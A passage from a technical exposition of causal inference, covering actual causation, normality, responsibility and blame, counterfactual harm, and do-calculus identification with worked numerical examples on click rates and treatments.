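### Which variables belong in the model?

If we model the bottle with only three variables, for the two throws and the shattering, the equation for the shattering is a maximum, as it was for the fire. The two throws are then parts of a single cause. Suzy's throw becomes a cause by itself only when we add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Adding them seems fair, since they represent something that happened.

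However, a similar addition changes the verdict on the fire. Let "match alone" be match × (1 − lightning), and rewrite the equation as

fire = max(lightning, match alone).

The forest burns in the same circumstances as before. But "match alone" was 0 in the actual case, and if we hold it there and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is not part of any cause. Halpern considers this a strength, because a modeller who includes that variable evidently cares whether the lightning was responsible. This defence helps little in a dispute, because the arsonist's lawyer could use this model, and the prosecutor could add "lightning alone" instead and get the opposite result.

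Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, constructs an endless series of models in which the same event alternates between being a cause and not being one. Each model adds one variable to the last and preserves every relation among the old ones. The proof uses the 2005 definition. Halpern finds the result disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice, where few new variables are relevant. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests a sensible check: if the verdict stops changing as one adds variables, there is strong reason to accept the model.

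### Same equations, different verdicts

Two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink. The second waits until the antidote is in and then adds poison, and the victim lives.

- no poison = 1 − antidote
- survival = max(antidote, no poison)

Compare the bottle, if we take Billy's throw for granted and treat Suzy's throw and her hit as one variable:

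- Billy hits = 1 − Suzy throws
- bottle shatters = max(Suzy throws, Billy hits)

The equations and the actual values of the variables are the same in both cases. Any definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the antidote like Suzy's throw, and under Halpern's definition both are causes. But Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) say in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that most people deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival, because without the antidote there would have been no poison to neutralise.

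Bochman (2018) argues in *On Laws and Counterfactuals in Causal Reasoning* that the difficulty in identifying what caused a particular event comes from relying on counterfactuals. He shows that two sets of causal rules can support all the same counterfactuals and still justify different claims about what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock also use counterfactuals, but add information about what is normal.

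### Normality and its price

In their account, a model also includes a ranking of *worlds*, or complete assignments of values to the endogenous variables, by how normal they are. Some worlds may be incomparable. A cause must have a *witness*, a world in which the altered values prevent the outcome, and the witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. For the antidote, the witness is a world where the second bodyguard adds poison without waiting for the antidote. This is less normal than the actual world, so the antidote is not a cause.

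Normality also helps with omissions. Suppose a homeowner's flowers die in hot weather while she is away:

flowers die = hot × (1 − watered)

The neighbour's failure to water the plants is a but-for cause, but so is the failure of everyone else on the street. If the neighbour had promised to water them, a world where she does so is at least as normal as the actual one, so her omission counts as a cause. If nobody expected her to water them, the normality ranking can exclude that world, and her omission then doesn't count as a cause.

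People do seem to judge causes in this way. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist later needs a pen and has none left. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average agreement was 2.2 that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 that the assistant did.

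The drawback is that actual causation becomes subjective, value-laden, dependent on context and vague. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this, because they think that the equations are objective once suitable variables have been chosen, and that actual causation is a specialised notion for assigning responsibility afterwards. Their view is coherent, but it means that a court can't establish the cause as a neutral fact before asking who was at fault, because views about how people ought to behave have already influenced the finding about the cause.

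Normality is also hard to combine with the 2015 definition. The witness for Suzy's throw is the third row of the table, where Billy throws at an intact bottle with perfect aim and misses. This is as contrary to the story as poison without the antidote, so a rule that excludes one seems likely to exclude the other. The 2005 definition allows a more ordinary witness, in which neither child throws, but the 2015 definition rules it out because Billy did throw.

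### A rival that starts from an open question

The philosophers Andreas and Günther (2025) don't begin by supposing that the cause was absent. They discard information until it is an open question whether the cause and the effect occurred, and then check whether adding the cause brings about the effect. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, sets out their definition. Roughly, C is a cause of E if one can do the following:

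1. Keep some of the facts and equations, including the equations for everything downstream of C, so that what remains settles neither C nor E.
2. Keep as many facts as possible, so that any larger set would settle C or E.
3. Add C, and find that E follows.
4. Discard only facts that depart from the default, unless they are upstream or downstream of C. Events normally count as departures and absences as defaults.

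In the fire example, we first discard the facts about the lightning and the match, since keeping either would settle that there is a fire. The equation alone then leaves open whether there is one. Adding back the lightning produces a fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself, and so is the match. This is closer to ordinary speech than calling them parts of a cause. The definition also counts Suzy's throw as a cause, but not Billy's, because we can keep the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

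It can also distinguish the fire from a case with the same equation. A bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the equation is survival = max(no poison, antidote). To leave survival open, we would have to discard the absence of poison. That absence is a default, so the fourth condition fails and the antidote is not a cause of survival.

Beckers proves that a definition based on what would happen without C gives the same results as this account in every model, so the account is not a real alternative to counterfactual ones. He also argues that the account gives the wrong answer in preemption cases where the backup is itself a default. Its fourth condition requires the same kind of judgement as normality does.

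### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no answer is too coarse for many purposes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a given vote became decisive, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6. In the fire example, the lightning and the match each have degree 1/2.

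The degree of *blame* is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, where 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Only the first company's dumping is a cause. But if the second company thought the first was equally likely to dump 50 kg or 100 kg, its degree of blame is 1/2, because its 60 kg would have been decisive only in the 50 kg case.

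Some evidence suggests that people reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which a modified version of the responsibility measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual model.

*AUDITA* (2026) applies the measure to incidents involving several autonomous AI agents. Its model has a variable for each message and for each required intervention that no agent made, such as an unsent halt command. An omission is included only if some agent had a duty to act, so the choice of variables depends on norms. The scores measure causal contribution, not intent.

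Such audits are limited by computation. Even checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large models. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm guaranteed to list every actual cause. Woydt and colleagues found it practical for models with up to 15 variables, but the logs of a large group of agents could easily contain more.

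### Harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. The harm is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default − actual utility).

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With no treatment as the default, and survival worth 1:

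- Treatment 1 saves 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of patients. It kills nobody who would have lived, so the harm is 0.
- Treatment 2 also saves 0.8. Half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

An AI system that maximises survival is indifferent between the two treatments. A system that maximises utility minus λ times the harm, for any positive λ, chooses treatment 1. It needs an SCM to make this choice because the survival rates are identical.

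Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action and use a default *utility* instead. If following the guidelines is the default action, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction does zero measured harm, even though the patient has been harmed. Under their definition, an event harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default utility and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one, using the 2015 definition of causation. The default plays a similar role to normality. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a country where he can't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls this definition of harm an appealing starting point for safety specifications that developers could verify against a model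 of the world.

An example from Beckers and colleagues shows what such a specification would have to settle. A self-driving car approaches a stationary vehicle and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Bob's utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the vehicle and 1 if it hits neither.

- hits fence = steers
- hits vehicle = vehicle ahead × (1 − hits fence)

Holding "hits vehicle" at its actual value of 0 and removing the steering gives Bob a utility of 1. If the default is that he is uninjured, the steering harmed him. But without the steering, the car would have hit the vehicle, giving him a utility of 0. Beckers and colleagues therefore distinguish *strict* harm, which also requires that the alternative would not in fact have been worse, so the steering was not a strict harm.

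Bob disagrees. He says the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved to safety. The manufacturer's model has only two options, to steer into the fence or to do nothing. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

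## When can the effect of an intervention be computed without performing it?

We calculated the click rates, 0.50 for showing everyone the post and 0.40 for showing everyone the alternative, from equations we wrote ourselves. An analyst usually has only data and, at best, a causal graph. These are sometimes enough to compute the effect of an intervention, but in other cases no amount of data would be enough.

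The effect of X on Y is *identifiable* in a graph if any two models that have this graph, and give the observed variables the same distribution, also agree on P(y | do(x)). The effect can then be determined without knowing the exact equations. The definition in Pearl (1995), *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, covers only *positive* distributions, in which every combination of values of the observed variables has nonzero probability. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that have the same graph and give the observed variables the same distribution, but disagree on the effect.

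### The three rules

The do-calculus is a set of rules for rewriting an expression that contains do() until only ordinary probabilities remain, which an analyst can estimate from data. Each rule permits one kind of change if a d-separation holds in an altered version of the graph. X, Y, Z and W stand for sets of variables that don't overlap, and X and W may be empty.

- **Rule 1, dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. This is the usual test of independence, applied to the system in which someone has set X.
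- **Rule 2, exchanging an intervention for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths, which run through the causes of Z. If X and W block all of these, seeing z and setting z have the same implications for Y.
- **Rule 3, dropping an intervention.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into Z. There is one exception. If a member of Z is an ancestor of something in W, once the arrows into X are gone, it keeps its incoming arrows.

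A barometer shows why rule 3 needs the exception. Air pressure moves the needle and also affects the chance of a storm, and a clerk copies the needle's position into a log:

log ← needle ← pressure → storm

Pushing the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, and rule 3 gives P(storm | do(needle)) = P(storm). But suppose we also know the log entry. An entry of "low" is normally evidence of a storm, but not if someone pushed the needle to "low", so we can't drop the intervention. Rule 3 doesn't apply because the needle is an ancestor of the log, so the exception keeps the arrow from pressure to needle and the path from needle to storm stays open. The reason is clearer in the version of the rules with switches, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. The needle is a collider between its switch and the pressure, and conditioning on the log, which is downstream of the needle,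 connects the two.

Rules 2 and 3 of do-calculus are enough without rule 1. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) shows that whenever rule 1 applies, rule 2 can be used to turn the observation z into do(z), and rule 3 can then be used to remove do(z), with the same result.

### Adjusting for a common cause

In the click example, engagement Z affects both the post X and the click Y, and the logs record all three. By ordinary probability,

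P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | x, z). Without the arrows out of X, the only path from X to Y is X ← Z → Y, and Z blocks it. Rule 3 turns the second factor into P(z), because without the arrows into X the only path from X to Z is X → Y ← Z, which has a collider at Y. The result is the *back-door adjustment*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

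Every term on the right is a frequency in the logs.

- P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50
- P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

These match the earlier figures, but this time we used only the graph and the data.

The same formula works for any set Z that satisfies the *back-door criterion*, which requires that Z contain no descendant of X and block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Pearl gives a graph in which one variable is a common cause of treatment and outcome and also a collider on another path between them. The analyst has to adjust for this variable to block the first path, but doing so opens the second, so the analyst also has to adjust for another variable on the second path.

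### When nobody recorded the common cause

Suppose another platform doesn't record engagement. Its recommender selects either the post (X=1) or an alternative (X=0) and tends to select the post for engaged users. Because of a fault, the app displays the wrong one 10% of the time, whoever the user is. Let M be 1 if the app displays the post and Y be 1 if the user clicks. The graph is X → M → Y, with a hidden variable U (engagement) that affects X and Y.

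The recommender selects the post half the time, so P(X=1) = 0.5. The post appears with probability 0.9 if the recommender selected it and 0.1 otherwise. The click rates in the logs are:

| | App displays the post (M=1) | App displays the alternative (M=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender selected the post (X=1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Recommender selected the alternative (X=0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A direct comparison gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78 for users for whom the recommender selected the post, and 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22 for the others. The difference is 0.56, but some of it is due to engagement, which we can't adjust for.

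The rules still produce an answer. We begin with

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m).

1. P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x), by rule 2. Without the arrows out of X, the only path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M, and the collider at Y blocks it.
2. P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)), by rule 2 in the other direction. Without the arrows into X and out of M, no path connects M to Y.
3. P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into X and M, nothing connects X to Y.
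4. P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x' P(y | do(m), x') P(x' | do(m)), by ordinary probability. Here x' runs over both values of X, whichever value x we are setting.
5. P(x' | do(m)) = P(x'), by rule 3. Without the arrow into M, only the path through the collider at Y connects X and M.
6. P(y | do(m), x') = P(y | m, x'), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of M, the only path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, and X blocks it.

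Putting these together gives the *front-door formula*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x' P(y | m, x') P(x').

Surprisingly, step 2 adds a second intervention. The derivation needs it to remove the first, because no rule removes do(x) from P(y | do(x), m) directly.

The inner sum is the effect of what the app displays. It is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for the post and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the alternative. Therefore

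- P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58
- P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42

Selecting the post raises the click rate by 0.16, less than a third of the observed 0.56.

We can check this by constructing two models with different hidden mechanisms that fit the logs. Let U be 1 for engaged users, who make up half of all users, and 0 for the rest. In the first model, the recommender selects the post for exactly the engaged users, so X = U, and the click probability is 0.2 + 0.2M + 0.4U. In the second, 90% of the users for whom the recommender selects the post are engaged, compared with 10% of the others, and the click probability is 0.15 + 0.2M + 0.5U. Both models reproduce the table, and both give 0.58 and 0.42.

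The formula holds whenever M satisfies the *front-door criterion*: M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, no back-door path connects X and M, and X blocks every back-door path from M to Y. In Pearl's example, X is smoking, M is tar in the lungs and Y is cancer, with a hidden gene that might cause both the craving to smoke and the disease. The example meets the criterion only if smoking causes cancer solely through tar, which is a strong assumption. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) uses rules 2 and 3 to extend the criterion to more graphs.

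### When no formula exists

If the logs did not record what the app displayed, we would be left with X → Y and a hidden common cause U of both. Pearl calls this a bow pattern. No formula gives the effect of X on Y in this graph, which we can prove with two models. In both, U is a fair coin and X = U. In model A, Y equals X, except that it takes the opposite value 10% of the time. In model B, Y equals U with the same error rate. Both models fit the graph because an arrow allows for an effect of zero.

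| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y=1 \| X=0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The post has an effect of 0.8 in one model and none in the other, but the two models' logs would look the same even with infinitely many users.

The data do rule out some answers. In both models, 45% of all users saw the post and clicked, and they would still click if everyone saw it. The half who saw the alternative could add anything from 0 to 0.5, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same argument, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) lies between 0.05 and 0.55, so the effect lies between −0.10 and 0.90. An interval calculated this way always has a width of 1 and contains zero.

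A randomised nudge that affects X, and can affect Y only through X, can narrow the interval but does not in general make the effect identifiable. Pearl notes that the effect is identifiable if the equation for Y is linear, because the coefficient of X is then Cov(nudge, Y) / Cov(nudge, X). Without such restrictions on the functions, adding an arrow to a graph can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable but never the reverse, because every added arrow removes an assumption.

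### Do the rules find every formula?

Failing to find a derivation with the three rules doesn't show that none exists. In 1995, Pearl also didn't know whether the rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta proved in 2006 that they are, and Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently that year in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. So if no sequence of rules removes every do() from an expression, no other method can compute the effect from the same graph and data.

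*Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) points out that the rules don't specify the order in which to apply them. Both proofs therefore use an algorithm, and the package implements Shpitser and Pearl's version of it. The proofs show that the algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists, and that the rules can reproduce each of its steps. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes a modern form of the algorithm. A double-headed arrow again stands for a hidden common cause.

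1. Keep Y and every variable that affects Y by a route that doesn't pass through X.
2. Sort these variables into groups, putting two in the same group if a chain of double-headed arrows connects them. The effect is a sum of products with one factor for each group, namely the distribution of that group when someone sets all the other variables.
3. To calculate a factor, remove the variables outside the group one at a time. A variable is removable if no other variable is both downstream of it and connected to it by a chain of double-headed arrows. Removing it means treating it as set, which deletes all the arrows into it.
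4. If this works for every group, combine the factors. If it gets stuck, report failure.

In the front-door graph, the groups are {M} and {Y}. To isolate Y, we have to remove X and M. We can't remove X yet, because Y is downstream of it and shares a hidden cause with it. We can remove M, which deletes the arrow from X to M. Y is then no longer downstream of X, so we can remove X too. The bow graph has no M to remove first, so the algorithm fails immediately. Removing a variable only deletes arrows, so it can't stop another variable from being removable. The algorithm therefore never has to backtrack, and it is fast even on large graphs.

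When the effect of X on Y cannot be computed without performing the intervention, the cause is a structure in the graph called a *hedge*. It consists of two sets of variables, one inside the other. Within each set, chains of double-headed arrows connect all the members, and all the members lead to the same final variables, which affect Y by routes that avoid X. The larger set includes at least one variable from X, and the smaller set includes none. In the bow graph, the sets are {X, Y} and {Y}.

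Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, prove that a hedge always prevents identification by constructing two models that produce the same observational data but different effects. In the first model, the hidden causes are fair coins, and each observed variable is 1 if an odd number of its parents are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each coin reaches the final variables by two routes, so it cancels out. In the bow graph, this means that X always equals U, and Y, which is 1 only when X and U differ, is always 0. In the second model, the variables in the hedge's smaller set don't depend on any parents outside it, so Y is again always 0. Setting X cuts one of the coin's two routes, which makes Y equal 1 half the time in the first model but leaves it at 0 in the second. Adding a little noise to the models makes their distributions positive.

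A hedge shows that an effect is unidentifiable only if it is a hedge for that exact effect. One published statement of the result wrongly allowed a hedge for any part of the intervention or the outcome. Shpitser presents a counterexample, a graph in which the effect of setting A₁ and A₂ together is identifiable although the effect of setting A₂ alone is not. The error did not affect the algorithm. When the algorithm fails, it returns a pair of graphs from which one can construct a hedge, and *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) builds on that pair.

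### Other data and other interventions

Pearl (2012) wrote in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that these results closed "the chapter of nonparametric identification of causal effects". They cover only problems in which the analyst has a single distribution over all the observed variables, from data gathered without intervening, but researchers often have other kinds of data.

Researchers might want to know how cholesterol affects heart disease but be able to randomise only diet. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, prove that the do-calculus is complete for problems like this, and note that the 2006 theorems don't imply it. Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects*, prove completeness for effects within a subgroup when the data come from both observation and experiments.

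The rules can also show how to apply a result from one population to another. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age z, and New York's population is older but responds the same way at each age. Then the effect in New York is Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), where P* is New York's age distribution. If the cities differ only in language skills, which affect neither treatment nor outcome, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, even if language skills correlate with both.

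Soft interventions in general need a further extension, but the ordinary rules can handle some of them. When a policy chooses x with probability P*(x | z), its effect depends on P(y | do(x), z), which those rules can handle. For the platform's revised recommendation rule, this gives a click rate of 0.47, as the equations did. For conditional and random policies in general, Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, give a separate set of rules, the σ-calculus, and prove that it is sound. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* gives a provably complete method for random policies.

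### An identifiable quantity that the rules can't reach

Each of these completeness proofs for the do-calculus depends on an algorithm for the particular problem. Without such an algorithm, nobody could tell whether the rules were complete. There was also no general definition of completeness to test until *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, November 2026) supplied one.

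An effect is *do-identifiable* if a finite sequence of steps turns it into an expression that contains only the available distributions. The permitted steps are the three rules of do-calculus, four standard operations on probabilities (the complement rule, summing over a variable, the chain rule and conditioning) and ordinary rearrangement. The do-calculus is *complete* for a class of problems if every identifiable effect in that class is do-identifiable.

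By this definition, the do-calculus is complete for the original problem of 2006. It is also complete, including for conditional effects, when the data come from experiments that each set some variables and measure all the rest. It is not complete when each study may measure any subset of the variables.

The counterexample uses the graph

W ← X ← U → Z → T,

where U is hidden. One survey records X and Z, another X and T, and another Z and W. The task is to find P(w, t), although no survey records W and T together. The surveys do determine it, because of two equations that follow from the graph:

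- P(z, w) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, z)
- P(w, t) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, t)

The surveys provide everything in the first equation except P(w | x). There is one such equation for each value of z, so we can solve them for P(w | x) and substitute the solution into the second equation. If there are several solutions, they all give the same result, Σ_z P(t | z) P(z, w), because P(x, t) equals Σ_z P(t | z) P(x, z).

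To show that the rules can't derive this, Kivva and colleagues consider variables that are −1 or 1 with equal probability. Let c be the correlation between X and Z, a that between X and W, and b that between Z and T. The surveys reveal c, ca and cb, and the unknown correlation between W and T is cab. If c is not zero,

cab = (ca × cb) / c.

With c = 0.2 and both other survey correlations at 0.1, the correlation between W and T is 0.05, so P(W=1, T=1) = (1 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.2625. If c is zero, W and T are uncorrelated, but the formula can't show this because it divides by zero.

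A derivation from the rules depends only on the graph and uses just addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it would yield a single fraction of polynomials that is correct for every positive model, including those where c = 0. Kivva and colleagues prove that no such fraction exists.

The new result does not affect the 2006 theorems, and it depends on a restriction, stated in a footnote of the paper, that no step may introduce a new quantity into the expression. This rules out our solution, which treated P(w | x) as an unknown and solved for it. A calculus that allowed linear equations could solve this example. The target also contains no do(), so the failure is due at least as much to the permitted algebra as to Pearl's three rules. Still, merging studies that measured different variables is a common task, and an analyst who can't find a derivation can no longer conclude that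 the data are insufficient.

The rules can also be insufficient when the analyst knows more than the graph shows. In the gas grill example, the gas level makes no difference to the flame when the igniter is off, but the graph still has an arrow from gas level to flame. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (2020) extends the do-calculus to use such facts. With them included, there may be no fast algorithm for deciding which effects are identifiable.

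### From a formula to an estimate

Identification assumes the analyst knows the exact distribution of the observed variables. Pearl's 1995 paper explicitly ignores sampling error, but a correct formula can be useless with realistic amounts of data.

Suppose the platform in the first click example has 10,000 users, half of them unengaged, and shows the post to only 5 of the unengaged ones. The back-door formula gives the click rate of those 5 users a weight of one half, so one more or one fewer click among them would change the estimate by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is as large as the true effect. If no unengaged user saw the post, positivity would fail and the formula would have an undefined term. The formula for W and T has a similar weakness because it divides by an estimate of c. With 10,000 records, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.01, so if c is also about 0.01, the result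 is almost arbitrary.

Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, propose a definition of identifiability that takes sample size into account. The analyst chooses a probability distribution over SCMs, a class of estimators, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The effect counts as identifiable if some estimator in the class comes within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. A computer can search for such an estimator even where nobody has worked out the theory. But the result is only as reliable as the chosen distribution over SCMs, and an unsuccessful search may just mean that the class of estimators was too narrow.

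### Where does the graph come from?

A larger sample does not help if the graph is wrong. In the front-door example, suppose the recommender also sends a notification whenever it selects the post, so that X affects Y directly, and that engagement does not affect clicks. Let the click probability be 0.2 + 0.2M + 0.4X. This model reproduces every number in the logs, but in it the effect of selecting the post is the full observed difference of 0.56, while the front-door formula still gives 0.16. No test on the data could detect the mistake, because every distribution over X, M and Y is compatible with both graphs.

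In the discussion printed with Pearl's 1995 paper, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth objected that the back-door criterion requires every unobserved common cause to be blocked. They thought epidemiologists were wise to doubt such assumptions and to be cautious about calling a risk factor a cause. Pearl had already conceded that observational studies usually can't test the assumptions in a graph. He argued that any causal conclusion from such studies needs some causal assumptions, and that a graph states them precisely enough for others to dispute. This is a good argument for drawing a graph, but it doesn't support the assumptions in any particular graph.

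One reply is to learn as much of the graph as possible from the data. Tests of independence can narrow the possibilities to an *equivalence class*, a set of graphs that all imply the same independences. *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an algorithm that computes effects from such a class without choosing one graph from it. Many effects can't be computed this way, such as that of A on C when the class contains both the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C. The method also assumes faithfulness, because the search for the graph does. It would not help with the notification, because X, M and Y are all dependent on one another and there is no independence to learn from.

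Completeness is also harder to establish for classes of graphs. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) shows that whenever a rule fails for a class, some graph in the class violates it, but different failures may involve different graphs. So the rules' failure to derive an effect doesn't prove that the effect is unidentifiable in any one graph in the class.

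The other reply is *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how the answer would change if an assumption were false by a given amount. Suppose the notification adds d to every user's click probability. In the logs, the click rate is 0.4 higher when the recommender selected the post, whatever the app displayed. The notification then accounts for d of this difference and engagement for the remaining 0.4 − d. The total effect of selecting the post is 0.16 + d. An analyst who is confident that the notification adds between 0 and 0.05 can report an effect between 0.16 and 0.21. Selecting the post would have no effect only if the notification lowered the click rate by 0.16.

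## Which causal questions stay open even after perfect experiments?

Some causal questions have no answer even after every possible experiment, with unlimited data. Suppose a trial flips a coin to decide which patients get a drug (X=1), and half the patients in each group recover (Y=1). Let U be another fair coin. Two models fit these results:

- the inert model, Y = U;
- the xor model, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

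| | Patients with U = 0 | Patients with U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inert model | stay ill either way | recover either way |
| Xor model | recover only with the drug | recover only without it |

In both models, P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) is 0.5 for either value of x. But the drug affects no one in the inert model and everyone in the xor model. A patient who took the drug and stayed ill would have stayed ill without it in the inert model, but would have recovered without it in the xor model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use a similar pair of models to show that no trial can settle whether a treatment is to blame for a particular death.

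### The causal hierarchy theorem

Almost every SCM has a rival of this kind. Bareinboim and colleagues make this exact by defining when one rung of the ladder of causation *collapses* to a lower one. For a given SCM, imagining collapses to doing if every SCM that agrees with it on the results of all experiments also agrees with it on all counterfactual probabilities. The *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that in acyclic models with finitely many variables and values, doing never collapses to seeing, and imagining almost never collapses to doing.

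"Almost never" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. A model's counterfactual probabilities form a finite list of numbers, so we can treat the model as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The exceptions take up no volume in that space, just as a line has no area.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a simple version of the construction behind the proof. It starts with the inert model and moves a small share ε of all patients out of each half. One of these groups now recovers only with the drug, and the other only without it. The recovery rates in the trial don't change, but the share of patients whom the drug cures rises from 0 to ε. When ε reaches one half, the result is the xor model.

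This construction needs some randomness. If every patient recovers with the drug and none recovers without it, the trial determines both potential outcomes for everyone. Fully deterministic models are therefore exceptions to the theorem, but an experimenter can't confirm that a system is fully deterministic. However many treated patients have recovered, one in a billion might not. Ibeling and Icard prove more generally that even with samples from every conceivable experiment, no sequence of statistical tests with a bounded rate of false positives is guaranteed to detect a collapse eventually. Experiments therefore can't verify any assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experimental results.

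*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that for language models the three rungs yield the same distributions, as long as the question conditions only on the root variable, where the process starts. This result doesn't cover questions that also condition on what the model actually wrote, which are the ones most like the question about the patient.

### Counterfactuals that experiments can settle

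The theorem doesn't imply that every counterfactual is out of reach. In the first click model, for example, half of the users saw the alternative post. How many of them would have clicked if the platform had shown them the post instead? An experiment gives a click rate of 0.50 when everyone sees the post. This is an average over the users who saw the post anyway, whose click rate in the logs is 0.62, and the users who did not:

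0.50 = 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × r, so r = 0.38.

Shpitser and Pearl (2012) note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that this works for any graph when X has two values. With three possible posts, the equation would have two unknowns, and only some graphs would supply the missing information.

Their general method is to draw a copy of the causal graph for each world in the question, with all copies sharing the same exogenous variables, and to merge any variables that must be equal. They then check each group of variables connected by hidden common causes. Experiments can't settle the question if, and only if, some variable enters one of these groups with two conflicting values. The pair Y_0 and Y_1 always has such a conflict when X has an arrow into Y, because both depend on the same U_Y but one has X=0 and the other X=1.

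Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that only a theory of counterfactuals can separate the testable ones from the rest and identify the assumptions that would make the rest testable. In linear models, experiments settle every counterfactual. This is a good reply to a blanket ban, but researchers still have to justify assuming linearity. If U is symmetric around zero, every experiment on X gives the same results under Y = 2X + U as under a model in which Y is U when X = 0 and 2 − U when X = 1. Yet for someone whose Y is 3 without treatment, the first model predicts 5 with treatment and the second predicts −1.

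### Bounds

Data that do not determine the probability of a counterfactual may still limit it. Using the equations for the click model, we calculated a probability of 0.14 that a user who saw the alternative and did not click would have clicked on the post. With only the logs and a perfect experiment, we might be able to find only a range for this probability.

- Users who saw the alternative and did not click make up 0.36 of all users. Those who saw it and clicked make up 0.14.
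- Of all users, 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 saw the alternative and would have clicked on the post.
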